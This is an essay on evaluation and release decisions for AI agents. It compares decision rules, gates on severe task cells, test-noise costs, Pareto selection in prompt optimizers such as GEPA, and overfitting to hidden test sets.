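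*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four standard rules for choosing without probabilities: maximin, minimax regret, Laplace's rule of treating all possibilities as equally likely, and Hurwicz's rule, which combines the best and worst outcomes. All four pick B when applied to the two success rates without the shares. A developer has a good reason to choose A only if they know that irreversible tasks are rare and that failures on them are not extremely damaging.

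### Unknown shares, attackers and duties

Developers often don't know how common irreversible tasks are or how much worse it is to fail at them. Suppose these tasks could make up anything from 0.5% to 5% of use, and their failures could be 5 to 100 times as harmful as ordinary ones. In the case most favourable to A, choosing B adds as much harm as 36 ordinary failures per 1,000 tasks. In the case most favourable to B, choosing A adds as much harm as 762. B is the clear choice by minimax regret, and Savage thought the rule reasonable in cases like this.

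Rawls objected to using probabilities with no evidence behind them. Harsanyi replied that people can't avoid doing so. Someone who must choose between $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses reveals which result they think is more likely. Applying maximin likewise amounts to treating the worst outcome as nearly certain. A rough guess may therefore be better than none, and it can still favour B. If there is a 90% chance that an irreversible failure is 5 times as bad as an ordinary one and a 10% chance that it is 200 times as bad, the expected ratio is 24.5, well above the threshold of 12.

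A worst-cell rule is easier to justify when someone is trying to make the agent fail. An attacker who can choose the task will choose one the agent does badly, so how often each task came up in the past doesn't predict how often it will come up under attack. Wang and Scarlett describe the same connection between finding the best minimum and playing against an adversary. But many attackers control only part of the traffic. If 5% of requests come from attackers who always ask for irreversible actions, and the rest keep the usual mix, irreversible tasks rise from 2% to 6.9% of the total. The cost threshold then falls from about 12 to 3.4. The developer can still use an average, as long as it includes the attackers' requests.

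A duty to each group is a different kind of reason to use a worst-cell rule. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed mainly about moral ideals rather than decision theory. Harsanyi added up everyone's benefits impersonally, while Rawls tried to capture autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. A hospital that owes every patient a minimum standard of care can't excuse poor care for one group by pointing to excellent care for another, even if it knows exactly how large each group is.

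A gate fits such a duty better than worst-cell ranking does, because the hospital has no duty to make other patients worse off to give one group a trivial gain above the minimum. Rawls argued that letting one person's greater benefit override another's interests treats the other person as a mere means. Harsanyi answered that, by the same standard, it would be worse to sacrifice one person's important need for another's trivial one.

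### What a gate adds to cost weights

When the shares and costs are known, a weighted average can do much of a gate's work. The right weight for irreversible tasks is

q · k / (q · k + 1 − q).

If irreversible tasks make up 2% of the work and failing one is 20 times as bad as failing any other task, they get about 29% of the weight. Agent A's weighted score is 88.5 and Agent B's is 90.3, so B wins without a minimum score on any task type. Requiring at least 90% on irreversible tasks would also select B.

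The gate and the weighted score can lead to different choices when a candidate falls just below the floor. If A improved to 89% on irreversible tasks, its weighted score would be 91.1, so it would beat B on expected cost but still fail the gate. The gate also sets no limit on how many ordinary failures are accepted to meet the floor. If the only candidate above the floor succeeded on 70% of ordinary tasks and 96% of irreversible ones, choosing it over the original A would add 67 ordinary failures for every irreversible one it prevented. With a cost ratio of 20, that choice would raise the expected cost.

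A gate adds most when the harm from different failures is too uncertain or controversial to put into a formula. The developer has to decide only what failure rate is tolerable in the cell, and this limit still applies if the share of irreversible tasks changes. It also stops gains on the many ordinary tasks from offsetting a decline on the few irreversible ones. But any limit implies a trade-off, which the developer can check by calculating how many ordinary failures it is accepting to avoid each irreversible one. If nobody would defend that number, the limit is probably wrong.

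### The price of noise

Even a sensible floor can cost more than it saves if the test is too small. The expected cost of using a gate on one candidate is roughly

π · r · V + (1 − π) · a · H + n · c.

Here π is the chance that the candidate is sound, r is the false rejection rate and a is the false acceptance rate. V is the value lost by rejecting a sound candidate, measured as its advantage over the current system until the next release. H is the net harm from releasing a bad candidate. The test uses n episodes, each costing c.

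The next table applies this formula to the twelve-cell example from the section on noise, with a floor of 80%. A sound candidate succeeds 90% of the time in every cell, while a bad one has one cell at 70%. The other figures are invented: four in five candidates are sound, rejecting a sound one costs $100,000, and each episode costs $2. The last two columns show the expected cost in thousands of dollars.

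| Rule | Releasing a bad candidate costs $50,000 | Releasing a bad candidate costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Release every candidate without testing | 10.0 | 400 |
| Reject every candidate without testing | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Gate on the measured score, 50 episodes per cell | 10.5 | 38.2 |
| The same gate with one stricter retest | 2.7 | 39.8 |
| Gate on the 95% lower bound, 50 episodes per cell | 81.0 | 81.0 |
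| Gate on the 95% lower bound, 200 episodes per cell | 13.5 | 13.5 |

If a bad release costs little, the plain gate is slightly worse than no gate, because the loss from rejecting sound candidates outweighs the harm it prevents. The retest fixes this for an average of about $30 in extra episodes. If a bad release costs $2 million, the larger test is easily worth its $4,800.

With 50 episodes per cell, the lower-bound gate rejects nearly everything, so the developer would save money by keeping the old system and not testing.

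### Between the average and the worst cell

Several rules fall between a plain average and worst-cell ranking. The table shows what each requires and how it treats the two agents when 2% of tasks are irreversible.

| Rule | What the developer must set | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average over expected use | Shares | A |
| Cost-weighted average | Shares and costs | B if the cost ratio is above about 12 |
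| Floor of 90% on irreversible tasks, then the average | One floor and the shares | B |
| Conditional value at risk | Shares and a minimum group size | B if the minimum size is below 6% |
| Worst-cell ranking | Nothing beyond the cells | B |
| Pareto set | Nothing beyond the cells | Keeps both |

I think the best default for agents is to set floors on a few severe cells and let the average decide everything else. This protects the cells where a failure does most harm, and it needs far less testing than floors everywhere. Suppose only two of the twelve cells are severe. The developer can divide the same 600 episodes into 200 for each severe cell and 20 for each of the other ten. A lower-bound gate on the two severe cells then rejects the sound candidate about 2% of the time, compared with 99.7% when all twelve cells have floors and 50 episodes each. However, the average becomes noisier, with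 its standard error rising from 1.2 to 1.8 points. A failure in one of the other ten cells may also go unnoticed, so this works only if the developer has correctly judged which cells are severe.

Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst part of the data, is more useful when nobody can list the severe cells in advance. Li, Namkoong and Xia connect their version to Rawls's concern for the worst-off group, but they set a minimum size for the worst part so that a tiny group cannot determine the result. They suggest basing this minimum on the smallest group the developer wants to protect. In their warfarin data, it is 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

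With a minimum group size of 5%, the failure rates in the worst groups are 12.8% for agent A and 12% for agent B. With a minimum of 10%, they are 10.4% and 12%, so A has the lower rate. This calculation counts every failure equally. If irreversible failures do more harm, the developer also has to give them more weight in the loss.

A weighted average uses the data most efficiently and makes its trade-offs explicit, so it is hard to beat when the weights are well supported. When people disagree about the weights, Savage's group version of minimax regret offers a compromise. It takes the largest shortfall that any member expects from each option, then picks the option for which that shortfall is smallest. Suppose a release committee agrees that an irreversible failure is 20 times as bad as an ordinary one, but one member expects 5% of tasks to be irreversible and another expects 0.5%. Per 1,000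 tasks, the first expects A to do 122 units worse than B, and the second expects B to do 24 units worse than A, so the committee would choose B.

### Keeping several candidates

A developer who is still improving a system doesn't have to pick a winner yet. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every cell and better in at least one. The *Pareto set* consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates. Both agents belong to it, because A is better at ordinary tasks and B at irreversible ones.

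GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a tool that improves the prompts in an AI system, uses this idea. It repeatedly picks a version of the prompts from a pool and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model then uses the results to rewrite one of the prompts. If the new version does better on those tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set.

To pick the next version to improve, GEPA finds the top scorers on each validation task (each task is one cell) and drops any that another version dominates. It then chooses at random among the rest, favouring those that lead on more tasks. A version with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it solves a task the others can't.

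Agrawal and colleagues used the small model Qwen3 8B to compare this with two other ways of picking the next version. The table shows test scores in percent.

| Version to improve next | HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | IFBench (following instructions) | HoVer (checking claims) | PUPA (protecting private data) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 |
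| Always the best average | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 |
| One of the four best averages | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 |
| Drawn from the Pareto set | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 |

Pareto selection improved the average by 12.44 points, about twice as much as always continuing from the best version. In one example, a search that always continued from the best version soon stalled because every attempt tried to refine the same strategy. On IFBench, always continuing from the best version made the final prompts worse than the original ones.

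This supports keeping varied candidates during a search, but not releasing the one with the highest minimum score. GEPA itself returns the candidate with the highest validation average, as does a variant, *AdaGEPA* (2026). The Pareto set can also contain terrible candidates, since leading on one task may be enough to stay in it. A final pass/fail check is still necessary if some failures are unacceptable.

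*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, extends the method from prompts to code and whole agents. The method raised a Gemini Flash agent's accuracy on the ARC-AGI puzzles from 32.5% to 89.5%. The main ablations tested detailed feedback and solving related problems together, so the gain can't be attributed to Pareto selection alone.

Other recent work addresses the cost and noise of comparing so many candidates. *ParetoSaddler* (2026) keeps a Pareto set of scaffolds for quality and running cost. Running each task three times instead of once during the search raised the quality of its best scaffold on held-out tasks from 75.71% to 81.35%. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) drops weak prompts early and uses the remaining tests on the others. This generally found better Pareto sets than testing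 every prompt equally.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for automatic improvement. It used GEPA and three other optimizers to try to improve two scaffolds running GPT-5.4, on 97 banking tasks and 89 command-line tasks. GEPA changed the average success rate by +0.8, −0.8, +2.7 and −1.8 points in the four settings. The 2025 result came from a much weaker model and different tasks, so these small changes don't contradict it, but they suggest that its large gains may not carry over to strong agents.

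All 16 improved agents solved some tasks that the original agent had failed in all eight attempts, but failed every attempt at others that the original had solved. One agent's average score rose 5.2 points even though it lost 10 banking tasks this way. The average hides such losses, although some are probably due to chance, since an agent can easily fail all eight attempts at a task it rarely solves.

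A stricter gate did not solve this problem. Wang and colleagues replayed the optimizers' decisions with a gate that required a higher average and allowed only a small mean loss on tasks the current version could do. The candidate that later proved best survived in 6 of the 16 searches, compared with 15 under the original gates. The original gates also kept many weaker candidates, so the comparison partly reflects how many candidates each gate let through. Still, the result is a good reason to use a lenient gate during a search and apply the strict one only before release.

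### Overfitting to a gate

A gate becomes less informative each time a developer uses it to guide changes, because the score in a known cell rises more than the agent improves. Part of the extra rise is luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a scaffold that all have a true success rate of 80% in one cell, and runs 50 independent episodes with each. The best measured score will typically be about 90%, and it will fall back to about 80% on a new test. The developer may also read the failed tasks and write instructions that help the agent pass those tasks but not others of the same kind.

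*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out that GEPA and a similar tool, SkillOpt, assume that gains on their selection data carry over to unseen examples. We can check this assumption for two optimizers, HyperAgents and AHE, using Wang and colleagues' results on the banking tasks. Their table gives each part's contribution to the total gain, from which we can estimate the gain on that part's own tasks.

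| Optimizer, with the Codex scaffold | 50 training tasks | 20 validation tasks | 27 test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgents | +8 | +9 | +2 |
| AHE | +6 | +6 | +5 |

The optimizers used the training and validation tasks but not the test tasks. HyperAgents has the larger total gain, but most of it doesn't carry over to the test tasks, while almost all of AHE's does. With only 27 test tasks, the difference could be partly chance. Still, a developer who compared the two on the tasks used during the search would have picked HyperAgents, which might do worse on new tasks.

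Wang and colleagues used their findings to design another optimizer, AGE. When choosing which version to build on, AGE breaks ties for the best average in favor of the one with the fewest losses compared with the original agent. It beat the four earlier optimizers on average success in all four settings. But the comparison used the same two benchmarks that had inspired AGE's design, so tests on other benchmarks would be more convincing.

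Fresh tasks avoid much of the problem because nobody has adjusted the system to them. But they may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the tester should run the current system on them too.

Reusing a hidden set of tasks and telling the developer only whether a candidate passed takes less work than writing new tasks for every candidate. Suppose a developer can submit ten candidates and will release the first one that passes. If each bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that one gets through could be as high as 50%. Using 99.5% confidence bounds instead of 95% ones limits that chance to at most 5%. With a floor of 99%, a candidate then needs 528 episodes without a failure instead of 299.

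This correction works only if the developer learns only that a version failed. If the tester also reveals which cells or tasks went wrong, the developer can aim the next version at them, and the hidden set gradually turns into training data. But without those details, the developer can't fix the cause of the failure.

The practical solution is to keep two sets of tasks for each severe cell, one open and one hidden. Developers can study the open set as much as they like, while the tester uses the hidden set only for release decisions. After a fixed number of decisions, the tester moves the hidden tasks to the open set and writes new hidden ones. The old tasks can still show whether a repaired fault has returned, but passing them is no longer good evidence that the agent will handle new cases.
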